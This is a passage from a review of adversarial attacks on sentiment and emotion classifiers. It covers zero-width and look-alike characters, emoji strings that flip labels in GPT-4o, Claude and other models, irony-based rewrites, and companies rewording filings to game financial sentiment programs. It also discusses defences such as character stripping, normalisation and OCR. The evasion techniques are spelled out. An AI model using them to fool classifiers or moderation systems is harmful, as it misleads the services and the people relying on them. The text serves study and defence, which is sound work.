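### Drop the character or mark it as unknown?

Pajola and Conti's experiments with zero-width characters alone show how much the effect depends on the tokeniser. In "I ha[zero-width space]te this album", a word-level model doesn't recognise the word "hate". It receives "I this album" if it drops unknown words, or "I [unknown] this album" if it marks them.

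Whether a model drops or marks unknown characters matters more for a character-level model. Dropping them makes the letters h, a, t and e adjacent again, so the attack fails, while marking them leaves unknown tokens between the letters.

They tested this on Sentiment140, a collection of 1.6 million tweets with positive and negative labels. They used about 75,000 negative tweets with at least one word that VADER, a free sentiment program, scores as negative. They put one zero-width character in the middle of each such word, or one between every pair of letters. There was no search and no query to the target. The table gives the share of these negative tweets that each model labelled positive:

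| Model | Unknown items | No attack | One per negative word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, words | dropped | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Recurrent network, words | marked | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Recurrent network, characters | dropped | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Recurrent network, characters | marked | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Linear model, words | dropped | 14.9% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
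| Linear model, characters | dropped | 12.1% | 22.2% | 29.6% |

Pajola and Conti conclude that models that mark unknown items are generally more vulnerable than models that don't. Their results support this for the character-level networks, but not for the word-level ones, where both designs did equally badly.

The last row shows that dropping isn't always safe for characters either. This linear model counts sequences of up to five characters, so a zero-width space in the middle of "hate" removes "hat", "ate" and "hate" from the count.

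In the third row, the error rate falls from 5.3% to 3.7%, though it should not change if the network drops every inserted character. The injection program also splits each tweet into words and joins them again, which may have changed something else in the text.

### Zero-width characters against commercial services

The same two edits also worked on most of the commercial sentiment services that Pajola and Conti tried. They used 1,094 hateful tweets and recorded how negative each service judged them to be, from 0 (not negative) to 1 (extremely negative). These are the medians:

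| Service | No attack | One per negative word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM Watson | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| VADER | 0.35 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

VADER's result is unsurprising, because the attack hides the words that VADER scores as negative. The attack's success against the three commercial services is more impressive, because the attacker prepared the text without querying them.

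Amazon's service resisted the zero-width character, but TextBugger's most effective edit against the same service was usually a visible space inside a word. The service probably removed the zero-width character, which protects against this attack but not against misspellings in general.

The medians summarize scores, so they don't show how many labels flipped. A negativity score of 0.05 may also mean that the service rated the tweet neutral. Pajola and Conti acknowledge that their attack can only weaken the evidence for a label and can't steer the classifier towards a chosen one. The emotion experiment suggests that other invisible changes, combined with a search, can do so.

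They also tested IBM's Tone Analyzer, an emotion service that returns a set of tones for each text. They compared the sets before and after the attack using intersection over union, as in the tests of AdvChar. For example, if "anger, sadness" became "anger", the score would be 0.5. The median was 0.5 with one character per negative word and 0.33 with characters between all letters, although about 40% of the texts kept the same tones.

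Pajola and Conti informed the companies. All these figures date from 2021 and shouldn't stand in for a test of the current services.

In the same year, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2021), in *Unicode Evil*, changed the label given by Google's service from negative to positive by replacing "bad" with the look-alike "bâd". The accent is visible, so this edit is closer to a misspelling than to an invisible change. Their program, EvilText, substitutes similar letters in words that appear on a list of positive and negative opinion words, and it uses no feedback from the target. It flipped every label of a simple classifier (logistic regression) on three collections of film reviews.

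Positive texts were harder to turn negative than negative texts were to turn positive, as with DeepWordBug. This may be because hiding a positive word removes positive evidence without adding any negative evidence.

### Stripping characters, and what breaks

Pajola and Conti propose deleting zero-width characters before the text reaches the model. On VADER, this restored the original scores. They argue that normal English sentences don't contain such characters, but many people use emoji in their sentences, and some emoji are joined by a zero-width character. Deleting it splits the emoji into separate ones.

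Many emoji are made of simpler ones linked by the zero-width joiner (U+200D). In Di Cristofaro's examples, the face with spiral eyes consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a "dizzy" symbol, and the emoji of two women kissing consists of a woman, a heart, a kiss mark and another woman, linked by three joiners. A program that strips every joiner splits the kissing emoji into four separate emoji. An emotion classifier trained on the joined form may not recognise the result, so stripping joiners as a defence could change the label it assigns.

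*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) keeps apart two characters that would otherwise merge into a single shape. Many ordinary Persian words are spelled with it. A safer rule would delete zero-width characters only between Latin letters, where they rarely have a purpose, and keep them in emoji and other scripts.

Reordering and deletion controls need different treatment, since removing them leaves the scrambled letters behind. Boucher and colleagues recommend that the program first put the characters in the order the screen would show them and apply each backspace, then pass on the result. This does little harm to genuine text, which hardly ever contains a backspace.

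### Mapping look-alikes back

Unicode normalisation replaces different codings of the same character with a single one. The form called NFKC merges both kinds of equivalents that Unicode recognises. Canonical equivalents, such as "é" as one code point and "e" plus a separate accent, should always look the same. Compatibility equivalents, such as "A" and the wide "Ａ" used alongside Chinese characters, share an abstract meaning but may look different.

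Normalisation doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. A defender needs a separate table of look-alikes, and Boucher and colleagues call building a complete one daunting. Applying the table to every letter would also turn a Russian review into a mixture of two alphabets. NFKC normalisation does less damage, such as changing "x²" to "x2". Both methods also erase the decorative letters that people use on social media for style or emphasis.

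Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos think the only promising defence against their attack is to restrict the permitted characters, but they point out that almost all websites rely on Unicode. They count spelling correction, which a later section covers, among the defences that fail.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular large language models often recognise a look-alike and restore the original character. But they missed some, including a version of the digit 7 that people read easily. The study is about exam questions and doesn't measure sentiment.

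### A cleaner meets characters it wasn't built for

A defender who lists characters to remove has to guess which ones the attacker will use. Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, measured what happens when that list is incomplete. They attacked Laya, an open model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Language models wrote and labelled all 566 test items, 106 of which belong to a sentiment set with three options. The results for character changes combine all 566 items, so they show how a text classifier behaves but not how it handles sentiment in particular.

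Their main version of Laya labels 87.1% of the unedited items correctly. These are the shares of its correct answers that several edits destroyed:

| Edit | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters throughout | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Zero-width space after 30% of characters | 36.5% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 30% of letters | 19.7% |
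| Cyrillic look-alikes for 10% of letters | 5.7% |
| Right-to-left override | 2.6% |

Zero-width spaces, which had no effect on DistilBERT, were the most damaging edit here. The losses rose with the growth in token count (rank correlation 0.96). But adding a zero-width space after every character doubles the text's length in characters, a much larger change than the five edits in *Bad Characters*.

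Khan and Akhil P wrote two cleaning programs. The first removes zero-width spaces and replaces Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words. They finalized its code before testing it on tricks it wasn't designed for, including soft hyphens, joiners, full-width forms, Greek look-alikes and variation selectors (invisible characters that choose between two versions of a symbol). Without cleaning, these tricks turned an average of 34.9% of the correct answers into wrong ones. With the first program, the average was still 23.7%.

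The second program, written with the list of attacks in mind, applies NFKC, removes all format and control characters, and maps Cyrillic and Greek letters. It reduced the loss to 1.5%, which shows how well cleaning can work when the defender knows which attacks to expect. Retraining was much less effective. A model trained on character noise did only 3.7 percentage points better than a control model on unfamiliar tricks.

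Neither program changed the main model's accuracy on unedited items. This is weak evidence that the cleaning is harmless, because the items are synthetic and real posts may contain many more emoji. Emoji matter here because the second program removes every format character, including the joiner that holds some emoji together.

Even the rule for Cyrillic letters inside Latin words may miss a word if an attacker replaces every letter. For example, all five letters of "peace" have Cyrillic look-alikes, so the altered word would contain no Latin letters.

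### Reading the picture instead

A defender can avoid relying on lists of characters by giving the model the text a person sees. Boucher and colleagues rendered each text as an image, used optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into text, and passed that text to the model. In tests on attacked sentences for an English–French translation system, this stopped all the attacks that used zero-width, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used homoglyphs.

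Using OCR lowered the standard score for translation quality by 6.2% on unedited text, because OCR misreads some characters. The effect on sentiment classification, where misreadings would act like accidental typos, was not measured. An attacker can also target the OCR software. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a tampered OCR model that adds invisible characters to its output when the image contains a certain pattern.

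Pajola and Conti suggest running the model on both the original and the cleaned text and comparing the results, so a service may not have to rely on one cleaned version. If removing invisible characters changes a review's label from positive to negative, the service can send the review to a person. This doubles the computation, and an emoji joined by an invisible character could cause a false alarm, but the service keeps the original text. Boucher and colleagues offer a free online tool that checks whether a text contains such characters.

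## Emoji sequences, and whether readers still see the same emotion

Readers can see emoji, unlike invisible characters, and people add them to messages partly to express a feeling. Emoti-Attack (Zhang, 2025) changes a classifier's label by putting one string of emoji before a text and another after it, without changing the words. It succeeded 96% of the time against RoBERTa on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels plus neutral. It is less clear how many of the new labels are wrong, because the emoji may have changed the emotion that a reader sees.

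### How the attack learns its emoji

The strings can contain picture emoji, such as a grinning face or a flame, and emoticons typed with ordinary characters, such as ":)" and "QaQ". For a text x, the attacker looks for strings s and s′ that satisfy

$$f_{tgt}(s \oplus x \oplus s') \neq f_{tgt}(x), \qquad f_{sen}(s) = f_{sen}(s') = f_{sen}(x)$$

where ⊕ joins the pieces, f_tgt is the classifier under attack and f_sen is a separate sentiment model. The second condition requires both strings to have the same sentiment as the text, so a cheerful message should get cheerful emoji.

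With 1,000 emoji to choose from, there are 10¹⁵ strings of length five, far too many to try. Zhang instead trains a generator, a network that takes in a text and writes a string one symbol at a time. It learns in two phases:

1. The generator learns from pairs of texts and emoji strings, guided by the sentiment model, until it can produce strings that suit a text.
2. It then proposes strings for the target classifier and receives a reward when they push the label towards a wrong one. A smaller reward for variety stops it from repeating itself.

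Zhang includes the first phase because the second, which uses reinforcement learning to improve by trial and error, often settles on poor solutions on its own. The attack tries to raise a margin like Charmer's, but calculated from log-probabilities. If a message starts with probabilities of 0.6 for joy and 0.2 for love, the margin is ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.10. Emoji that change the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.5 raise the margin to 0.51, and the label changes from joy to love.

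Training only penalizes the generator for producing a string with the wrong sentiment, and a large enough reward for fooling the classifier can outweigh that penalty. Zhang doesn't report how many of the successful strings met the sentiment condition.

Attacks also get a stealth score, αδ + (1 − α)γ, where δ is 1 if the sentiment model gives the text and both strings the same label and 0 otherwise, γ falls from 1 to 0 as the strings get longer, and α sets the balance between the two. Zhang claims that every text has a successful attack with a score arbitrarily close to 1. This can't be true if length counts at all, because every attack adds at least one symbol. With α = 0.5 and a permitted length of zero to ten, a single emoji gives γ = 0.9, so the best possible score is 0.95. The claim that a successful string always exists is also poorly supported. It rests on the huge number of possible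 strings, but none of them would work against a classifier that ignored emoji.

### Results by data set and model

Zhang tested the attack on GoEmotions and on Tweet Emoji, a collection of Twitter posts. These are the success rates when the attacker may try up to 1, 3, 15 or 30 strings per text:

| Classifier and data set | 1 string | 3 strings | 15 strings | 30 strings | Average queries with 30 |
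|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, GoEmotions | 79.5% | 90.3% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 3.77 |
| BERT, GoEmotions | 73.1% | 77.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 8.10 |
| RoBERTa, Tweet Emoji | 71.5% | 86.8% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 3.85 |
| BERT, Tweet Emoji | 40.5% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 90.6% | 6.62 |

The query counts are much lower than those of TextBugger or Charmer, but they don't seem to include the queries used to train the generator.

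Large language models were about as easy to fool. With up to 30 strings, the success rates were:

| Model | GoEmotions | Tweet Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Gemini-Exp-1206 | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 86.0% |

Limiting the attacker to 15 strings lowered these figures by only 3 to 5.5 percentage points. Zhang calls GPT-4o the most robust of the five models, which is true on GoEmotions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on Tweet Emoji. All of GPT-4o's results are whole percentages, as they would be if the test used 100 texts, which would be too few to reliably tell GPT-4o from Claude on GoEmotions. All five models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

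The experiments lack a baseline because Zhang doesn't report how often adding random emoji, or emoji that merely suit the text, changes the label. Some of the success may therefore come from emoji in general rather than the trained generator. As with ChatGPT, the language models also needed a test on unedited text.

The formula also compares the classifier's new label with its previous one, which may already have been wrong. If Zhang's success rate follows the formula, it counts a change from a wrong label to the right one as a successful attack. This matters on GoEmotions because even good classifiers make many mistakes there. *Emo Pillars* (2025) claims the best result on the collection with an F1 score of 0.55 out of 1. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.

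### Is it really "zero perturbation"?

Zhang reports a perturbation rate of 0% for every experiment on BERT and RoBERTa because the original words stay the same. Adding the universal trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" would also score 0%, as would putting "I don't mean a word of this:" before a compliment, even though that changes the compliment's meaning. By edit distance, every emoji is at least one insertion and ":)" is two.

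Zhang also describes emoji as less noticeable than changes to words or letters, but a small user study suggests otherwise. In *EmoRAG*, a paper on systems that search documents before answering a question, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 32 volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how much inserted characters stood out. Emoji scored 4.66, and emoticons scored below 1.75. However, half of the samples were computer code, where an emoji looks more out of place than in a tweet. Noticeable emoji can still work as an attack, provided they don't change the label that people would give the text.

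Adding an emoji can easily change the emotion readers see in a neutral sentence. "I'm moving to Leeds next week" expresses no clear feeling, but it reads as happy with a party popper after it and sad with a crying face. A classifier that changes its label in these cases is working correctly. Neutral comments are common in GoEmotions, making up 12,823 of the 36,308 training comments that have exactly one label, according to *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026).

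The sentiment condition should rule out a crying face after a neutral sentence, but it is too coarse for emotions. Suppose someone writes "You came all this way to see me!" and a classifier labels it joy. Adding a row of hearts before and after it changes the label to love. The hearts and the sentence are both positive, so the attack meets the condition, yet many readers would probably agree with the new label. *ISBC* (2026) sorts the GoEmotions labels into 12 positive, 11 negative and 4 ambiguous, with neutral separate. A condition on polarity would let a joyful comment move to any of the other 11 positive labels.

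In Zhang's notation, the sentiment model has the same labels as the target, so the check may distinguish more than polarity. But it would still label the emoji and the text separately, never in combination. A laughing face is cheerful alone but may look bitter after "My flight is cancelled again".

The Tweet Emoji dataset, which Zhang describes as posts with "associated emoji usage patterns", may have a more basic problem. If the classifier's task is to predict which emoji the writer used, adding other emoji gives it direct evidence for a different answer.

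Zhang reports no test with human readers, though one could settle much of this question. One group would label the plain texts and another the same texts with emoji, using the classifier's own list of labels. If the first group chose joy and the second chose love, the classifier's change from joy to love would not be an error.

### Stretched words, capitals and exclamation marks

Other edits that leave the wording intact also need to be checked for whether readers still see the same emotion. Stretching a word adds emphasis, so "That was sooo kind" is warmer than "That was so kind". Capitals and exclamation marks make "I TOLD YOU TO WAIT!!!" sound angrier than "I told you to wait".

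Research on speech gives some indirect support. *Masking important information to assess the robustness of a multimodal classifier* (Cohen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that associate a high-pitched, intense voice with positive emotion and high arousal, and a low-pitched one with negative emotion and low arousal. It also cites studies in which speakers changed their pitch, loudness and duration to distinguish words with opposite meanings. Stretched vowels and capitals look like written substitutes for duration and loudness, but these studies don't show how readers respond to spelling.

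Adding capitals or repeated letters usually leaves a text's polarity unchanged, but it may change the emotion. A complaint in capitals is still negative, but GoEmotions has separate labels for annoyance and anger, so a classifier that switches from annoyance to anger is probably right. Switching from gratitude to anger because of the extra letters in "sooo" would be a mistake. Charmer most often inserts punctuation marks and symbols, so anyone using it on an emotion classifier would first need to check its edits again.

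These edits are most likely to change the strength of an emotion, which many emotion datasets can't record. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) points out that most of them label which emotions a text expresses, but not how strongly.

### What readers saw in attacked reviews

Several studies have asked people whether an attack preserved polarity. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested attacks, including a version of HotFlip that replaced words rather than characters, on a recurrent network that had labelled 96.8% of short Yelp reviews correctly. They ran each attack at a weaker setting, which left accuracy at about 92%, and a stronger one, which left it at about 75%. Crowd workers judged 50 successful examples per attack and setting, half originally positive and half negative.

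| Reviews | Natural to read | Same sentiment as original | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72% | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| HotFlip, weaker | 62% | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| HotFlip, stronger | 48% | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TextFooler, stronger | 74% | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Tsai and colleagues, weaker | 30% | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| Tsai and colleagues, stronger | 28% | 33% | 33% | 34% |

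(TextFooler has no weaker setting here because even its mildest version did more damage than that.)

For 40% of the weaker HotFlip examples, readers saw the opposite sentiment, so the classifier's new label was correct. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks "cheat" by reversing the opinion, and that stronger attacks preserve sentiment less well. But HotFlip preserved it better in the stronger setting. With 50 examples per row, the difference between 44% and 57% could be chance. It could also be real, because the weaker setting allowed HotFlip to change only one word, and the one word that can flip the label of a short restaurant review is often the word that states the opinion.

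The study gives another reason to be cautious about automatic scores. HotFlip's weaker attack scored 92.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share, but readers judged 69% of the attack's examples to be bad paraphrases.

Attacks that succeed equally often can differ enormously in how well they preserve the label. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, trained a generator to rewrite reviews, much as Zhang later trained one to write emoji. One version cut the classifier's accuracy to 75.6%, but two annotators recognised the original sentiment in only 12% of its reviews and couldn't judge 80% of them. Three changes raised the 12% to 68%:

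- aiming for a narrow win for the wrong label, such as 60%, instead of near certainty (46%);
- using word vectors that keep opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" apart (64%);
- copying the words that matter least to a classifier directly from the original (68%).

The final version still cut accuracy to 77.4%, so it preserved labels better with almost no loss of effectiveness as an attack. The annotators saw only a small sample, but the difference between 12% and 68% is large. In a later comparison with crowd workers, the final version preserved sentiment better than HotFlip and TextFooler.

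### People as attackers

If programs often change a text's meaning, people might preserve it better. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to fool a RoBERTa classifier by replacing words in IMDB reviews while preserving their meaning and grammar. The workers saw which words mattered most to the classifier and how each change affected its prediction. A second group rated the sentiment of the edited reviews from 1 to 5.

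| Attacker | Label flipped | Flipped reviews that kept their sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 |

The query counts cover only attacks that flipped the label and kept the sentiment. People needed very few queries but were the worst at preserving sentiment. This may be because the words the interface highlighted often carried the opinion, tempting people to change them. Their successful edits read about as naturally as the programs' edits.

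TextFooler kept the sentiment in 93% of reviews here and 69% in the Yelp study. Length probably explains much of the difference. The Yelp reviews averaged 34 words, while IMDB reviews usually run to a few hundred. In one of the IMDB examples, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". That reverses the sentence's opinion, but readers of the whole review still rated it 1.0, the most negative score, presumably because the rest was so clearly negative.

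The two studies also counted unclear cases differently. In the Yelp study, a "cannot tell" answer counted against the attack. Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, the middle of the scale. This probably inflates all their figures for preserved sentiment.

### Irony

An attacker can also replace negative words in a review with positive ones and rely on the reader to infer the original meaning. Yi and Huang (2024), in *IAE*, did this to negative Chinese reviews from Amazon and from Meituan, a takeaway platform. In "He is a really terrible goalkeeper, allowing the other side to score six goals", "terrible" becomes "talented", but the six goals still make the intended meaning clear.

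Their program finds the adjective that states the opinion and the noun it describes. It replaces the adjective with a positive one that commonly goes with that noun, because a simple opposite may not fit. In Chinese, one opposite of "disgusting" is "delicious", which is wrong for a man who spits in public, so the program calls him "elegant" instead. It then adds a sentence of general praise, such as "It is really praiseworthy", choosing one that fools the attacker's own classifier.

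On Meituan reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 93.4% to 37.0% when the attacker's classifier was also a BERT model. (The starting figure is 93.4% in the paper's results table but 89.8% in its text.) On Amazon reviews, accuracy fell from 94.4% to between 53.8% and 67.0%, depending on the attacker's classifier. Replacing characters with similar-looking ones never reduced BERT's accuracy below 83.6% on either dataset.

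Four students judged 100 original and 100 ironic reviews. They identified the correct sentiment in 91% of the Meituan originals and 86% of the ironic versions. For Amazon, the figures were 90% and 84%. People therefore did far better than BERT, although there were few judges and they saw only examples that had already fooled a classifier.

Irony fails when nothing else in the review contradicts the praise. "The food is really unpalatable, and it's better to go to another restaurant" loses its meaning if "unpalatable" is changed to "delicious". Of 100 failed attacks that Yi and Huang examined, 38 had this kind of weak connection between the praise and its context, and 26 failed because the review was too long and contained too many other complaints.

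The goalkeeper sentence keeps its polarity even though an important word is changed to its opposite, whereas a one-word HotFlip edit often changes the polarity. But the students judged only polarity. A mocking compliment might sound amused when the original sounded annoyed, and an emotion classifier would have to tell those two emotions apart.

### Why emotion labels are harder to test

All the human studies above covered polarity. There is much less evidence on emotion classifiers. Apart from Emoti-Attack, the main results are Boucher and colleagues' test of invisible characters on six emotions and Pajola and Conti's test of IBM's Tone Analyzer. Both used edits that readers can't see. With visible edits, three features of emotion labels make it difficult to say what counts as an error.

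Some GoEmotions categories are very close to each other, such as joy and excitement, or sadness and grief. An untargeted attack only needs to push a text over the nearest boundary, and the label on the other side is often one that a reasonable person might have chosen. Rare labels add to the problem because a classifier has little chance to learn where their boundaries lie. The single-label training comments described above include only 39 for grief and 51 for pride.

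Annotators also disagree with one another, and *Emo Pillars* describes their agreement on GoEmotions as rather low. Suppose six of ten readers label a message joy and four label it love, but after an attacker adds hearts, six choose love and four choose joy. A classifier that switches from joy to love matches the majority both times, but a test that uses only the original label counts the switch as a successful attack.

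One text can express several emotions, and about 16% of the training comments in GoEmotions have more than one label. If a classifier's answer changes from "joy, gratitude" to "joy, love", a test that counts any change treats this as a complete success for the attacker, even though half of the original answer remains. Intersection over union would give the two answers a score of 1/3.

### Scoring an attack by its severity

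A flip from joy to love usually does less harm than a flip from joy to anger. A tester can take this into account by assigning a cost c to each change and averaging over the n texts:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

Here yᵢ is the label that people give the altered text and ŷᵢ is the classifier's label. An unchanged label costs 0. In this example, a change to another positive emotion costs 1, a change to an ambiguous one such as surprise costs 2, and a change to a negative one costs 4. Two invented attacks each target 100 messages that people label joy both before and after the attack:

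| Classifier's label after the attack | Cost | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| love | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| surprise | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| anger | 4 | 4 | 40 |

Both attacks have a success rate of 60%. Attack A has a severity of (50 + 12 + 16)/100 = 0.78, and attack B has a severity of (10 + 20 + 160)/100 = 1.90, more than twice as high. Reducing the labels to polarity would also distinguish the two attacks, but it would treat joy and love as identical.

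How serious it is to confuse two emotions depends on what the classifier is used for. A company that counts happy customers may not need to distinguish joy from love, but a helpline that sends frightened and angry callers to different teams does need to distinguish fear from anger, although both are negative. The numeric codes for the labels don't measure how serious a confusion is. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), the six emotions are numbered alphabetically, so joy (2) is as close to fear (1) as it is to love (3).

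Published success rates aren't enough to calculate severity, which requires a table of which labels changed into which. Zhang's results for GoEmotions give only the total.

### Adding the speaker's voice

Some emotion recognisers use speech as well as text, which gives them a second source of evidence when the words are damaged. Cohen and colleagues built one by combining BERT, which processed the transcript, with the speech model wav2vec 2.0, which processed the sound. They trained it on about 12 hours of acted two-person conversations and compared it with text-only and sound-only versions.

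The text attacks hid every adjective, every noun, or the same number of random words. The sound attacks raised or lowered the pitch by half a tone. The combined model was more resilient to these changes than the models that used only text or only sound.

These tests are weaker than most attacks on text classifiers because nobody searched for the words or pitch that would do the most damage, and the attacks changed only one source at a time. Hiding the adjectives in a sentence may also remove the emotion from the transcript, which would leave a text-only model little evidence to detect it from. The combined model can still detect the emotion in the voice.

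Cohen and colleagues also avoided the hardest cases. They left out about 25% of the recordings because the annotators hadn't agreed on a label, and merged "happy" and "excited" into one category. Their recogniser chose between only four emotions, so the results don't show whether a voice would help it tell joy from love.

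## Rewriting financial text for machine readers

Most attackers so far have been researchers testing a classifier. Companies also have a reason to influence one, because investment funds run programs on company reports and trade on the results. Deliberate misspellings such as "l0ss" would look ridiculous in an annual report, but companies can choose their words, and there is evidence that they do so with these programs in mind.

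### Counting machine readers

Public companies in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used the SEC's download logs to estimate what share of a company's readers are programs. If one internet address downloads the filings of more than 50 companies in a day, they count all its requests that day as machine downloads. They also count requests from known web crawlers. By this measure, machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, or from 39% of all downloads to 78%.

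Cao and colleagues estimate how large a machine audience a company could expect when it wrote a report. They use the average number of machine downloads of the company's earlier filings, from 390 to 30 days before the new one.

A download doesn't prove that a program analysed the text, so the count is an upper limit on machine readership. Two checks suggest that the count is still a reasonable measure. Half of the ten biggest downloaders were hedge funds known for computer-driven trading, such as Renaissance and Two Sigma. The first profitable trade also came sooner after filings with more expected machine downloads, by 13 to 22 seconds for an increase of one standard deviation.

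### A word list as a natural experiment

The simplest sentiment programs count words from a list. Suppose a list of negative words contains "litigation", "decline" and "loss". The sentence "Litigation and a decline in sales led to a loss" has three of them in ten words, so it scores 30 per 100. "Court cases and lower sales took earnings below zero" reports the same bad news but scores 0.

Analysts had long used the negative words in a general psychological dictionary from Harvard. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published word lists for financial documents, which became the leading ones for sentiment programs. The average filing contains about 4 negative words per 100 by the Harvard list and 1.63 by the Loughran-McDonald list.

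The publication gave Cao and colleagues a natural experiment, an outside event that lets researchers compare groups before and after it. If companies write for programs, those with many machine readers should have cut the Loughran-McDonald words after 2011. They had no new reason to cut words that appear only on the Harvard list. Let D be a filing's Loughran-McDonald score minus its Harvard score. The estimate is then

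$$(D_{\text{high, after}} - D_{\text{high, before}}) - (D_{\text{low, after}} - D_{\text{low, before}})$$

where "high" and "low" are the companies in the top and bottom thirds by expected machine downloads. Suppose D falls from −2.40 to −2.60 in the high group and from −2.40 to −2.45 in the low group. The estimate is −0.20 − (−0.05) = −0.15. Subtracting the low group's change removes trends that affect every company, such as a recovering economy.

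The two groups moved in parallel until 2010. After 2011, the high group used fewer Loughran-McDonald words relative to the low group, while the Harvard score showed no such break. *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary of the study by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of machine downloads went with a fall of 0.1 percentage points in negative words, about 6% of the average score. In a 30,000-word report, that would mean about 30 fewer negative words out of 490.

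Companies with many machine readers also cut back on words from Loughran and McDonald's other lists, which cover litigation, uncertainty, and weak and strong claims. Cao and colleagues also ran emotion software on 43,462 recordings of conference calls from 2010 to 2016, and it rated managers' voices as more positive and more excited at companies with more machine readers. This evidence is weaker than the word counts because there was no event like the 2011 publication to help show whether machine readers caused the difference.

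The published version of *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* adds a second event, the release of BERT in 2018, and again attributes a fall in measured negative sentiment to machine readership. BERT has no list of words to avoid, so a company would have to find out which wording works. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that investor-relations departments test drafts on software, which amounts to a black-box attack done by hand.

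The BERT test probably uses a different measure of machine readership, because the SEC stopped publishing its download logs after June 2017. The published version also uses the share of a company owned by investors with AI capabilities.

### Clearer writing or manipulation?

Cao and colleagues call some of the changes companies made for machine readers innocuous or even welcome, such as tagging tables properly so that a program can process a filing more easily. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, filings were 0.24 standard deviations easier for a program to process.

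The choice of negative words is harder to judge. The pattern fits manipulation well because it appeared after the list did, in the companies with the most machine readers, and for the words on the list. It was also stronger among companies with more to gain from a good score, such as those that needed outside finance, and among those less likely to be sued.

But the design compares group averages, so it can't show what any manager intended. Loughran and McDonald had also found that some of their word lists predicted lawsuits and market reactions, so a company's lawyers could have learned from the same publication to avoid those words for the sake of human readers. Companies whose filings are heavily downloaded tend to be large, with actively traded shares, and may have followed this research more closely. The groups moved in parallel before 2011, which rules out a difference that was already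 growing, but they could still have responded differently to the publication itself.

A count of negative words also falls whether a company rewords a loss or omits it. Replacing "loss" with "earnings below zero" keeps the information and misleads only the program, whereas leaving out the bad news misleads people too, and the lower negative score then correctly reflects the text. The steady Harvard score is some evidence that the filings didn't become more cheerful in general, though it is also just a word count. The study makes a good case that companies write with programs in mind, but a weaker case that they deceive those programs.

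### GPT-3 against word lists

Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment spin*, tested how easily someone could do this on purpose. He had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite negative sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, the labelled financial sentences described in the first section. The rewritten sentences fooled word-list methods close to 99% of the time, but methods that use context, such as BERT, remained robust.

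The example about court cases suggests why. A word list gives each word a fixed value, so the attacker only has to describe bad news in words that aren't listed, and English has plenty of them. A BERT model trained on financial sentences can learn that "earnings", "below" and "zero" together describe a loss. The main attraction of a word list is that anyone can see how it reaches a score, but that also lets the attacker see exactly what to change.

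BERT did well on sentences written to avoid a word list, but those aren't necessarily the sentences most likely to fool it. Random typos likewise did far less damage than deliberately chosen ones.

### Paraphrases chosen to fool FinBERT

In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) chose paraphrases with the target model in mind. They attacked FinBERT, a BERT model trained for financial sentiment, and FinGPT, a larger language model adapted to finance. The journal version appeared in 2026. The details and figures below come from tommijohnsen's review of that version, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*.

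For each sentence, GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases that should keep the facts and the meaning. The attack then scores each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x by a ratio of two similarities:

$$\frac{\text{similarity of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ according to GPT-4o}}{\text{similarity of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ according to the target}}$$

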